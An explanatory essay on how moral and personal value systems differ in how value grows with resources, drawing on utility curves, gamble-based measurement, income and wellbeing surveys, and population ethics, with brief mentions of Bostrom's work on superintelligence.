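# How value grows with resources in different moral and personal value systems

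## How value can grow with resources

Moral theories and personal ambitions differ over what is good and how much more of it extra resources could bring. Economists and philosophers describe the second difference with a curve that plots value against resources. For some value systems the curve rises steeply and then almost flattens, while for others it keeps rising as long as any resources are left to use.

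Suppose two people each receive a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Ana wants a good life at home, with health, close friends, absorbing work and time for all of it. One well-run planet would give her nearly all of that, so she would have little use for the rest of the galaxy. Ben wants there to be as many happy lives as possible. Every star can support more of them, so the last star matters as much to him as any other. Now suppose each is offered a coin toss, double or nothing. Ana should refuse, because a second galaxy would add almost nothing to her life and she could lose everything she wants. Ben would be indifferent if he cares only about the expected number of happy lives. If they shared a single galaxy, Ana could give Ben almost all of it and lose very little, which makes them good candidates for a moral trade (an exchange between people with different moral views that makes the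 world better according to each of them).

### The shapes a curve can take

Resources here are the matter, energy, space and time that someone can put to use. A returns curve v(x) shows the most value, on a given view, that an amount of resources x can yield. The curve assumes the best possible use, so a civilisation that owned every star could still produce far less value than the curve shows.

A linear curve, v(x) = x, rises by the same amount with each extra unit. A vaccination fund that pays the same price for each child protects twice as many children with twice the money, until every child is vaccinated. Linear curves are associated with separability, which means that the value of what happens in one region does not depend on what exists elsewhere. If a galaxy of happy lives is worth the same whether or not other such galaxies exist, two are worth twice as much as one. Ben holds this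 view, but selfish values can be linear too. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person values simulated copies of themselves linearly, and a thousand times as much as the things that everybody values.

When value is a concave function of resources, each additional unit adds less value than the one before. If v(x) = √x, for example, four times the resources give only twice the value. Most people value money roughly this way. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) think it plausible that the same is true of power. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives.

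If value is a bounded function of resources, it has a ceiling that it cannot exceed, however many resources are added. For example, 1 − exp(−kx) approaches 1 as resources x increase but never reaches it, and it approaches faster when k is larger. A literacy campaign has such a ceiling because no budget can teach more than 100% of a population to read. The square root function is also concave, but it has no ceiling.

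On a threshold-shaped curve, most of the value comes from reaching one level of resources. In the pure case, v(x) is 0 below some level t and 1 from there on, as with a bridge that carries no traffic until it is complete. Real thresholds tend to be softer, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example of foreign aid. It hardly matters whether a poor state gives 0.1% of its income, because the sum is too small to change much. The same percentage from an extremely rich state might give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life, and raising the gift to 1% or 10% would then add little.

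When value follows a convex curve, such as v(x) = x², each unit of resources adds more value than the one before. Ten telephones allow 45 possible pairs of callers and twenty allow 190, so doubling the number of telephones more than quadruples the number of pairs.

Some people see no value in additional resources (v(x) = 0), and others see harm in them (v(x) = −x). A strict defender of wilderness, for example, counts each additional valley in use as a loss. A falling curve makes sense only if someone is bound to use the resources or if merely having them does damage. Otherwise, the owner could leave the extra resources idle, so the best use of a larger stock would be at least as good as the best use of a smaller one.

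### Measuring value with gambles

Value can't be measured directly, so Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses comparisons between gambles to put numbers on the vertical axis. Human extinction with no morally valuable successor has value 0. A best feasible future, meaning one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, has value 1. A future F in between has value p if a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. For example, F has value 0.3 if a guarantee of F is as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

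To value a future worse than extinction, we can compare extinction with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability q and the bad future otherwise. If the gamble is exactly as good as extinction at some q, the bad future has value −q/(1 − q), on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. For example, someone who would need a 90% chance of the best future to make up for a 10% chance of some dystopia values that dystopia at −9.

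John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the theory behind this method, which requires a ranking of prospects that satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
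- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that offers A is better than the same gamble with B in A's place.

Many serious views fail at least one condition on this list. Someone who thinks the value of a great cathedral and that of a cured disease can't be compared violates completeness. Someone who holds that no amount of pleasure could make up for the smallest loss of freedom violates continuity. And a view made up only of duties, with no ranking of outcomes, gives the method nothing to measure. But a view can include duties and still meet the conditions. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, someone can rank all outcomes in the required way and still deny that one should always bring about the best. Such a person might judge a gamble with humanity's future to be better than the safe option, yet think it very wrong to take that gamble on other people's behalf.

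The resulting number is a share of the value attainable on one view. Because 0 and 1 are stipulated separately for each person, a future that scores 0.8 for both Ana and Ben is not equally valuable to them in any absolute sense.

### One coin toss and six curves

Total resources are scaled to 1. Having none is worth 0 and having everything is worth 1, though the exponential curve differs from 1 by a negligible amount. The choice is between half of everything for sure and an even chance of everything or nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on every curve, so which option is better depends only on the value of the sure half.

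| Returns curve | Value of a sure half | Value of the gamble | Better option | Smallest sure share at least as good as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.5 | equally good | 0.5 |
| √x | 0.71 | 0.5 | sure half | 0.25 |
| 1 − exp(−1000x) | almost exactly 1 | 0.5 | sure half | 0.0007 |
| x² | 0.25 | 0.5 | gamble | 0.71 |
| threshold at 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | sure half | 0.1 |
| threshold at 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | gamble | 0.8 |

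The last column shows how much these people differ. Someone with the exponential curve would be better off giving up 99.9% of the resources to avoid the coin toss, while someone with x² should choose the coin toss over a guaranteed 70%. If two people both have a threshold at 0.8, an equal split is worthless to each, so the obvious way to divide the resources is a lottery for the whole.

A single choice is not enough to determine a curve's shape. The threshold at 0.1 looks concave from this choice alone, but the same person would prefer an even chance of 0.1 to a sure 0.05, because 0.05 is worth nothing to them. A curve is concave only if the sure middle amount is at least as good as an even gamble between the two ends, wherever the ends lie.

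### The affectable universe and common-sense utopia

How much "everything" amounts to depends partly on physics. The expansion of space is accelerating, so even light leaving Earth today could only ever reach galaxies within a certain distance. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this region the affectable universe. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) puts its radius at about 16.6 billion light years. A ship that travels forever at half the speed of light gets half as far, so it has access to an eighth of the volume.

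Moorhouse and MacAskill use figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars. *A Map of the Universe*, by the astrophysicist Richard Gott and colleagues, gives a lower count of about 2 × 10²¹ stars that human radio signals will ever pass. Bostrom and colleagues give 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ for the stars that self-replicating spacecraft could reach. Part of that gap may come from the speed of the craft. By any of these counts, one star system is a tiny share of the total.

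By contrast, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them extremely happy. They can live on Earth or beyond it, choose from a wide range of cultures, and do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Ana would be delighted with this future. On Ben's linear curve, its value is about 10⁻²² if it occupies one star system out of 10²².

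*How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the summary that accompanies the essay, turns this into a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble. One time in ten, the gamble leads to a future as good as any could be, and otherwise humanity dies out a few centuries from now. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that their intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia, which would put its value above 0.1, though they go on to argue that this intuition is mistaken. For Ben, the gamble is 10²¹ times better.

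Magnitudes like these also affect how the six curves should be interpreted. The exponential curve in the table reaches 99% of its ceiling with only 0.46% of all resources, but that is still 92 million galaxies of the affectable universe. To reach 99% with a single star system, the constant in the exponent would have to be about 5 × 10²² instead of 1000.

### Satiable and insatiable values

Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, distinguishes people like Ana from people like Ben by whether their values are "resource-satiable". He credits the idea to a manuscript by Carl Shulman (2010), *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. Bostrom's paper is about fallback goals for a superintelligent machine, in case nobody manages to specify human values properly. He writes that some parts of human values are highly satiable, so a machine that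 cared about them even slightly would do much to satisfy them.

Bostrom imagines a machine that mostly wants paperclips and controls 10¹¹ galaxies. It is willing to trade 10⁹ of them to alien machines for something it wants a little. Suppose only 1% of that surplus reaches the trading partners, only 1% of the partners have any human-friendly values, and those values get only 1% of the weight in those partners' decisions. A thousand galaxies would still go to human benefit, which is far more than Ana could use. Ben would regard the outcome as an almost total loss, because a thousand galaxies are one hundred-millionth of what the machine controls. Bostrom says that aggregative theories like Ben's are not satiable. Under hedonistic utilitarianism, for example, which counts up happiness, one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten or ten billion already exist.

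Here, a value system is satiable if it can reach nearly all attainable value with a small share of the available resources. Satiability does not correspond exactly to any one shape of curve. The square root is concave but not satiable, since 90% of the value takes 81% of the resources. A bounded curve is not satiable either if its upper limit is far beyond what the available resources can reach. For example, 1 − exp(−0.01x) is almost a straight line as x, the share of resources used, goes from 0 to 1. A logarithm has no upper limit but can still be satiable in practice. Suppose a future's value is the base-10 logarithm of its number of stars, so that one star scores 0 and all 10²² available stars score 22. A single galaxy of 10¹¹ stars then gets half the maximum, and about 0.6% of the stars is enough for 90% of it.

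Satiability also depends on how rich the world is. Bostrom and colleagues describe a social planner who cares mostly about people's taste for cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. At some level of wealth, the cost of ending it becomes trivial and the planner ends it. A planner with no concern for animals would never end it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the example requires the weaker value to have no direct opponents and to compete with stronger values only for resources. Much moral disagreement does not meet this condition.

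### Wellbeing, overall value and risk

People who say that returns to resources diminish may mean one of three things, and they often shift between them. They may mean that a person's wellbeing rises more and more slowly as that person gets richer. They may mean that the world's value rises more and more slowly as total wellbeing grows, which is an ethical claim that could be true even if every extra unit of resources produced the same amount of wellbeing. Or they may simply dislike risk.

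Someone may prefer power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives because power has diminishing returns for them, because they are wary of a 90% chance of ending up with nothing, or because they see power over their own life as a different good from power over nine strangers. The preference fits all three explanations equally well, so it is hard to tell them apart.

The gamble method cannot settle the matter, because it reads everything off choices between gambles. Andreas Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses an approach that gives attitude to risk a function of its own, separate from the value of outcomes. Suppose Ben counts happy lives linearly but is cautious, and treats a probability p of winning everything as if it were only p². An even chance of everything then has the weight of a quarter, and he prefers the sure half.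 Now measure his returns curve in the usual way. A sure share x is as good to him as a chance p of everything when p² = x, that is, when p = √x. The method reports a square-root curve for a man whose valuation of lives is perfectly straight. (Strictly, he has broken the independence axiom, so the method should not have been used on him. In practice nobody checks.)

### Curves that change with scale, and groups of people

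A value curve can change shape as resources grow. At small scales, returns can increase even for someone who simply counts happy lives, because people in a town can specialize while a lone settler has to do everything. Later, crowding and scarce sites may reduce returns. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for such variations and assume that they even out at the largest scales, where one region of the universe is much like another. Any smooth curve is also nearly straight over a small enough range. Over the first millionth of the affectable universe, some 20,000 galaxies, the sharply bounded curve in the table departs from a straight line by only 0.05%. Two people who place very different upper limits on value could therefore agree about everything within that range.

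Adding up value across people also changes how total value grows with resources. Mogensen has questioned whether it is useful to call value linear in resources at all. With a fixed population, he would expect value to be strictly concave in resources, and doubling the population is not clearly the same as doubling the resources. One reply is that twice as many people need roughly twice as much to live on. Another is that future resources might make lives longer. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the similar point that returns may diminish less once money can buy time instead of entertainments one has no time for.

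When each person's wellbeing is concave in resources, total wellbeing is also concave if the population is fixed, but it can be linear if the population grows. For example, suppose a life on r units of resources has wellbeing √r − 1, so that one unit is just enough for a life that is neither good nor bad. If 100 people share 400 units equally, each has 4 units and their total wellbeing is 100. With 1,600 units, the same 100 people reach a total of 300, which is three times the wellbeing for four times the resources. With 40,000 units, they reach 1,900. If the population can grow instead, total wellbeing is highest when each person has 4 units, because that amount yields the most wellbeing per unit. At 4 units each, 1,600 units support 400 people with a total wellbeing of 400, and 40,000 units support 10,000 people with a total of 10,000.

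Even without population growth, one person can be enough to keep a group's demand from levelling off. If a group has 999 people like Ana and one like Ben, the 999 want about a planet each, but the group can still use every star because of Ben.

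## Ordinary human wants and the wellbeing that income buys

Most people's wants for themselves are more like Ana's than Ben's, and money can satisfy wants like hers only up to a point. A healthy person can't buy much more health, and a rich person's evening with friends lasts no longer than anyone else's. People also tend to buy what matters most first. An extra $1,000 may pay for heating and a dentist in a poor household, and for a slightly better hotel in a rich one. If this pattern continues at far higher levels of wealth, a world of people like Ana would have little use for most of the stars.

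How fast the returns diminish is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from surveys that ask people about their income and wellbeing.

### Logarithmic utility and its relatives

Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, as Daniel Bernoulli did in 1738. On this curve every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, so a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much as one from $200,000 to $400,000. An extra dollar adds ten times as much for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $100,000. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) relates the assumption to Weber's law, the finding that people notice a change in light or sound by its percentage rather than its absolute size. Similarly, a $100 raise means much less to a financial executive than to someone on the minimum wage, but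 a doubling of income might affect them both about equally.

The logarithm belongs to a family of curves that differ in one number, the elasticity of marginal utility, written ρ. Marginal utility is the wellbeing that one more dollar adds. When income rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by about ρ%. For an income y, the family is

u(y) = (y^(1−ρ) − 1) / (1 − ρ) when ρ ≠ 1, and u(y) = log y when ρ = 1.

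With ρ = 0 the curve is a straight line, and with ρ = 0.5 it has the shape of a square root. If ρ is greater than 1, the term y^(1−ρ) shrinks towards zero as income grows, so u approaches a ceiling of 1/(ρ − 1). With ρ = 2, for example, the ceiling is 1, and u reaches 90% of it when income rises tenfold from y = 1. If ρ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, so enough money could in principle raise wellbeing to any level.

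*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) estimated ρ from six large surveys that asked people how happy or satisfied with life they were, with about 212,000 observations from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The study looked at people aged 30 to 55, controlled for factors such as work, education and marriage, and searched for the value of ρ that best fitted the answers. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37), and it was much the same for men and women and for younger and older people.

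They also checked whether people compress the top of the happiness scale, so that a step from 8 to 9 stands for a bigger improvement than a step from 4 to 5. In a German survey that followed the same people, happier people's answers varied less from year to year, as a compressed scale would produce. Correcting for this lowered the estimate of ρ only to 1.24. On these numbers, the wellbeing that income buys has a ceiling, though ρ is not far above 1, the value at which the ceiling disappears.

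### Does wellbeing stop rising?

A better-known dispute is about whether wellbeing stops rising at an ordinary middle-class income. Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers that the polling company Gallup collected from US residents in 2008 and 2009. Gallup measured life evaluation by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. It measured emotional wellbeing with yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment or worry. Life evaluation rose steadily with log income over the whole range, but emotional wellbeing stopped improving at about $75,000 a year.

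*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. Killingsworth used an app that signalled people at random moments and asked how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". His sample of 33,391 employed American adults gave more than 1.7 million reports. The slope of wellbeing against log income was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. Killingsworth suggested that yes-or-no questions had hidden the rise in the studies that found a plateau. Someone who already answers "yes" to a question about enjoyment can't register further improvement, and well over 80% of higher earners' answers in those studies were at the top of the scale.

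Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the app data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people at each income. This group's happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising at the same rate, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They suggest that the misery left at high incomes comes from things like bereavement, heartbreak and depression, which money does little to relieve. They think the Gallup questions had measured unhappiness, so Kahneman and Deaton had found something true of unhappy people and applied it to everyone.

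All of these effects are small. The median happiness of people with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about 5 points out of 100. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

Comparisons between countries don't show a plateau either. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, used Gallup data from 155 countries to test the claim that income stops mattering once people have met their basic needs. Among countries with a GDP per head below $15,000, each doubling of GDP went with a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations in life evaluation. Among richer countries the rise was about 0.47. They also compared households within 98 countries, and in 61 of them life evaluation rose more steeply with income above a household income of $15,000 than below it.

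However, a global analysis that Killingsworth cites found that emotional wellbeing plateaus at an income of about $75,000 and life evaluation at a higher income. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American time-use diaries and a German panel that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. But *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries with more finely graded questions, found that daily emotions improve with GDP, including within the same country over time.

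The evidence now favours the view that wellbeing keeps rising with income for most people and plateaus for an unhappy minority. Both sides of the dispute accept steeply diminishing returns, so it matters less for the shape of the returns curve than you would think from the headlines. If wellbeing is logarithmic in income, it never stops rising, but someone on $10 million a year needs another $10 million to get the benefit that someone on $20,000 gets from another $20,000.

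### The very rich

Few surveys include many rich people. Stevenson and Wolfers used one American poll because it recorded incomes up to $500,000, but only eight of its 1,014 respondents earned more than that, and all eight were "very happy". To help fill this gap, Killingsworth compared 33,000 working Americans with a group of millionaires from around the world and a group from the Forbes list of the richest Americans, in a study he published himself in 2024. Average life satisfaction on a 7-point scale was just above 4 for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthy groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. People who earned about $500,000 averaged a little over 5, according to CBS News.

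The wealthy groups come from other people's surveys, so the curve's apparent continued climb may not reflect income alone. The millionaires appear to be the 2,129 people studied in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018). Each was worth at least $1.5 million, but their median personal income was only $100,000 to $150,000. Their satisfaction averaged 5.8. People on about $100,000 in Killingsworth's own sample averaged roughly 4.6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024).

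Income can't explain a gap of more than a point between people who earn similar amounts. Savings might, since they bring security, but so might the wording of the questions. The millionaires rated how strongly they agreed that they were satisfied with their lives, while Killingsworth's respondents rated how satisfied they were, from "not at all" to "extremely". People are probably more willing to agree strongly that they are satisfied than to call themselves extremely satisfied.

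Among the millionaires, the curve is nearly flat. Donnelly and colleagues found averages between 5.79 and 5.97 in every band of wealth, from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. Diener et al. (1985) surveyed 49 people from the Forbes list, each worth more than $125 million, and HCPLive's *Cash and Contentment* (2004) gives a score of 5.8 for the richest Americans. Between $30,000 and $500,000, Killingsworth's averages rise by about a quarter of a point with each doubling of income. If each doubling of wealth added as much, the six doublings from $2 million to $125 million would add 1.5 points, which would put the richest people's average above the maximum score. These surveys are decades apart, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a bounded curve better than a logarithmic one.

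### From incomes to galaxies

The difference between a logarithmic curve and a bounded one is hard to see in survey data. Someone whose income rises from $15,000 to $250,000 gets half the total benefit by $61,000 on the logarithmic curve, and by $48,000 on the bounded curve with ρ = 1.26. At much higher incomes, the logarithmic curve keeps rising while the bounded one levels off. The table starts from an income of $15,000 and scales each curve so that a rise to $250,000 adds 5 points out of 100, as in the app data. A thousandfold rise means an income of $15 million a year, and a billionfold rise means $15 trillion.

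| Elasticity ρ | Points from a thousandfold rise | Points from a billionfold rise | Most that any income could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 12.3 | 36.8 | no limit |
| 1.16 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| 1.26 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 1.37 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Physically, a billionfold rise would not take much. The average American uses energy at a rate of about 10 kilowatts, counting industry and transport as well as the home. If ten billion people each had a high standard of living that used a hundred times as much, or one megawatt, together they would use 10¹⁶ watts. That is about 6% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough for the waste heat to be a serious problem, so some industry would have to move into space. But it is only one part in 38 billion of the Sun's output.

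The Milky Way has 100 to 400 billion stars (Vallstrom 2024, *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*). If they were all like the Sun, ten billion people at this standard would need between one part in 4 × 10²¹ and one part in 1.5 × 10²² of the galaxy's energy. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, so the true share is larger, perhaps by a factor of ten. If each person instead used a billion times as much energy as an American does today, all ten billion would still need less than a thousandth of the Sun's output.

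Vallstrom concludes from diminishing returns like these that advanced civilisations may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which would explain why astronomers have seen no sign of them. The argument works better for a bounded curve than for the logarithmic one he uses. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of resources adds value, so whether expansion is worthwhile depends on what a civilisation must give up to do it. A few people like Ben would also give a civilisation enough reason to expand.

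The choice of curve also affects what Ana could offer Ben. Suppose she owns a galaxy and gives him 99.9% of it. If her wellbeing follows the curve with ρ = 1.26, she loses less than a millionth of a point. If it is logarithmic, she loses 12 points, more than twice the difference between living on $15,000 and living on $250,000. She would still be extremely well off, but she would have a reason to ask for something in return. Someone with logarithmic wants is therefore a much less generous trading partner than someone with bounded ones, even though it would be hard to distinguish the two with a survey.

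The surveys give different answers on whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Layard and colleagues put it above 1. Killingsworth's equal slopes imply a value close to 1. The steeper slope that Stevenson and Wolfers found among rich countries would imply a value below 1, although rich countries also differ from poor ones in ways that have little to do with private income, such as how well their governments work.

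### Problems with the extrapolation

Even a precise estimate of ρ would come from a narrow range of incomes. Going from $15,000 to $500,000 takes about five doublings, while a billionfold rise takes about thirty. Donnelly and colleagues mention a review of 31 studies of income and wellbeing in which only one sample included anyone who earned more than $150,000. Layard and colleagues excluded the top and bottom 5% of incomes, partly because happiness showed no clear relationship with income there. They suspected data errors or temporary changes in income, which is a good reason to exclude those incomes from a study of tax policy. But this leaves the assumption of constant elasticity with the least support at high incomes, where the extrapolation begins.

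Another difficulty is that wellbeing scales have a maximum score. If wellbeing were logarithmic, owning a galaxy would raise Ana's score by about 137 points on a 100-point scale. There may be a limit to how well a human life can go, or the limit may exist only in the questionnaire. Layard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged how long various noises lasted. Their ratings rose more and more slowly as the noises got longer when they had to use a scale from 1 to 7, but were roughly proportional to the true durations when they could use any number. A capped scale can therefore make a linear relationship look concave. The correction from 1.26 to 1.24 suggests that this is a small problem at ordinary incomes, but it can't rule out a large one among people who are far happier than anyone alive today.

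People may also adjust the scale to the life they know. Inuit in the Arctic and Masai in Kenya who lived without electricity or running water scored 5.8 on life satisfaction, the same as the richest Americans, according to HCPLive. They may have been just as satisfied, or they may have had a different idea of what a 7 would be like. In the second case, a 7 in a far richer world might mean a much better life than a 7 does now.

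The surveys also don't show that money causes the differences they measure. Cheerful people may earn more because they are cheerful. Lottery winners are a better test because they became richer by luck, and Donnelly and colleagues mention two studies of them. One found that 22 winners were no happier than other people, and the other found a small improvement in 137 winners after two years. When Layard and colleagues followed the same people from year to year, happiness still rose with income, though by less than in comparisons between different people. If part of the benefit comes from being richer than one's neighbours, a thousandfold rise for everyone would add even less than the table suggests.

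A more serious objection is that the data only cover things that money can buy today. In 1836 Nathan Rothschild, who may have been the richest man in the world, died of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics could now cure. A survey of rich people at the time would have shown that wealth did little to protect them from infections, but it would have been a serious mistake to treat this as a fact about human wants. Likewise, the plateau among the unhappiest Americans may only show that nobody yet sells a reliable cure for depression. If one became available, the curve would rise again at the income where people could afford it. New goods would increase the demand for stars only if they used a great deal of matter or energy. Antibiotics use very little, though a very long life or copies of oneself might use much more.

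Finally, a returns curve is supposed to describe how well an outcome satisfies a person's values, and people want things that don't make them feel better. A woman may spend her savings to find out how her brother died, and be no happier once she knows. Layard and colleagues studied happiness instead of choices partly because people often predict their own feelings badly, and partly because choices give such inconsistent results. Estimates of ρ from decisions under risk range from about 0 for game show contestants to more than 10 for people buying insurance. In a second sample of about 2,000 millionaires, Donnelly and colleagues asked how much more wealth it would take to raise their happiness by one point out of 10. About 37% said no increase would be enough, 22% said they would need twice as much, and 18% said 50% more. The pattern was the same among people with $1 million and people with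 more than $10 million. Those who named a figure seemed to expect a given percentage increase to add the same amount of happiness however rich they already were, as it would on a logarithmic curve.

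## Views that count only existing people or discount the future

Ben wants stars almost entirely for the sake of people who don't exist yet, most of whom would live in the very distant future. Someone could therefore want far fewer stars than Ben without setting any limit on how good a life can be, either by leaving out people who need never exist or by giving wellbeing less weight the later it comes.

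### Making people happy and making happy people

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics?* (2014) describes Linda, who would have been the happy daughter of Lucia and Leo if they had met. Ben thinks the world is worse without her. People who hold a person-affecting view disagree, because nobody is worse off.

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave this view its slogan in the 1960s and 1970s, that morality favours making people happy, not making happy people. Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* contrasts two principles a utilitarian might hold, the impersonal "We ought to increase happiness" and the person-affecting "It is better to do what affects people for the better".

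In *Population and Having Children Now*, Narveson argues that to benefit or harm people is to make them better or worse off than they were before. Nobody exists before conception, so nobody benefits from being created. He still calls the existence of people with good lives a good thing, but when he asks why it should matter to anyone, he points to parents and benevolent people who like the idea, and to everyone who gains from a newcomer's work and company. The case for filling a galaxy would then depend largely on the benefits to other people, including Ben's pleasure at the thought. *It's Good to Create Happy People* grants that Linda might not count as "better off" for existing, but replies that an outcome can be good without making anyone better off.

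Person-affecting views come in narrow and wide versions. The narrow version considered here counts only effects on people who will exist whatever we choose. The wide version also compares the lives of different possible people, so a world in which Lucia has a very happy child can count as better than one in which she has a different, less happy child. If the wide version adds up the benefits of all these lives, extra resources matter as much under it as they do to Ben. If it averages them, extra people add value only if they raise the average.

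Applied to misery, the narrow version implies that we are against making people miserable but not against making miserable people, as the Center for Reducing Suffering puts it in a reversal of Narveson's slogan. Almost nobody accepts that. Most people who like the slogan hold that there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life, but no matching reason to create a happy one. One explanation for this asymmetry is that a miserable child exists and can complain about having been created, while a happy child who was never created doesn't exist and has no complaint. Narveson denies that creating a miserable child harms the child, and objects mainly to the burdens that irresponsible parents leave to others.

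Under the asymmetry, value can fall as more resources are used to create new lives. Suppose settling a galaxy would create a quadrillion happy lives and one miserable one. An asymmetric view counts the miserable life against the project and gives no credit for the happy ones. On this view, leaving the galaxy empty is better than settling it, unless people who already exist gain enough to outweigh the miserable life.

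### Long lives for a fixed population

If only the eight billion people alive today count, value grows with resources only as much as those people's wellbeing does. An equal split of the affectable universe would give each person about two and a half galaxies, or more than a trillion stars. If their wellbeing has a ceiling like the one Layard and colleagues' estimate implies, the resources of a single star could bring all eight billion people very close to it.

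Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, suggests that future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and he sees no clear reason why their value must fall off sharply. If it doesn't, a small chance of living to enjoy them could outweigh everything else in a person's prospects. A 1% chance of a billion extra years, for example, equals an expected ten million extra years. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, argue similarly from the small chance of anti-ageing treatments or of uploading a mind to a computer. They conclude that person-affecting views might also imply that we should give priority to the far future.

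However, a long life does not necessarily need many stars. At the high standard of living described in the last section, which uses one megawatt per person, the energy that the Sun gives off in one second could support eight billion people for 1,400 years. If they could store all the energy that a Sun-like star produces in ten billion years, it would last them about 5 × 10²⁰ years. They would want more only if they cared about still longer lives or used energy much faster.

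People with greater mental powers might use resources much faster. On the estimates Bostrom cites, one star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so a mind that used a whole star would have the computing power of 10²⁵ brains. Even so, eight billion such minds would need less than a tenth of the Milky Way. Today's population would have a use for the whole affectable universe only if people had both enormous minds and almost endless lives.

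In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities if only the interests of people alive today matter. He assumes these people have 40 years left on average without such AI. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

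This calculation treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, so he also uses a curve from the same family as the income curves in the last section. Its elasticity is 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics research. On this curve, doubling a life multiplies its value by 1.67, so people should refuse the coin toss. The acceptable risk in the simple model falls only to about 93%. Because the elasticity is below 1, value on this curve rises without limit, and a life a billion times as long is about five million times as valuable.

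So the same person could be satiable in income but insatiable in years of life. But health economists study people who live for decades, so the elasticity they find may not apply to a life of a million years. Someone might love the first 10,000 years and find the next 10,000 repetitive.

Time also limits what a fixed population can use. About 170,000 people die every day, and without life extension everyone now alive will be dead in roughly 120 years. No ship could have travelled more than about 120 light years by then. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that a total utilitarian should always put safety before the speed of technological progress, while someone who counts only existing people must weigh the danger of moving fast against the deaths that come with delay.

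### Choices that affect who will exist

Most large decisions change who will be born. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now but leads to much better lives for the trillions who will live two or more centuries from now. The policy also changes when people have children, and with whom, so these trillions are different individuals from those who would have lived under business as usual. None of them is better off than they would otherwise have been. On the narrow view, the policy should be rejected because it causes a small loss for eight billion people and no gain for anybody.

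One reply is to accept this result. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom notes that on the person-affecting view, we have no general moral reason to influence which people will exist in the future. The view then requires nothing of us for the sake of distant generations, but few people can believe that it doesn't matter whether those generations live well or badly.

The wide version supports the carbon policy because the people who exist under it have better lives. Its drawbacks depend on how it combines the value of those lives. If it adds up their value, it also supports filling the galaxy, while if it averages their value, it can imply that adding a very happy person is bad just because everyone else is slightly happier than that person.

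A third reply is that our reasons to benefit future people are conditional on those people existing. Similarly, we should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. If there are going to be people in 200 years, we should want them to have good lives, but we need not create more of them. This view supports the carbon policy without requiring us to use the resources of other stars to create more people, which is the combination many people want.

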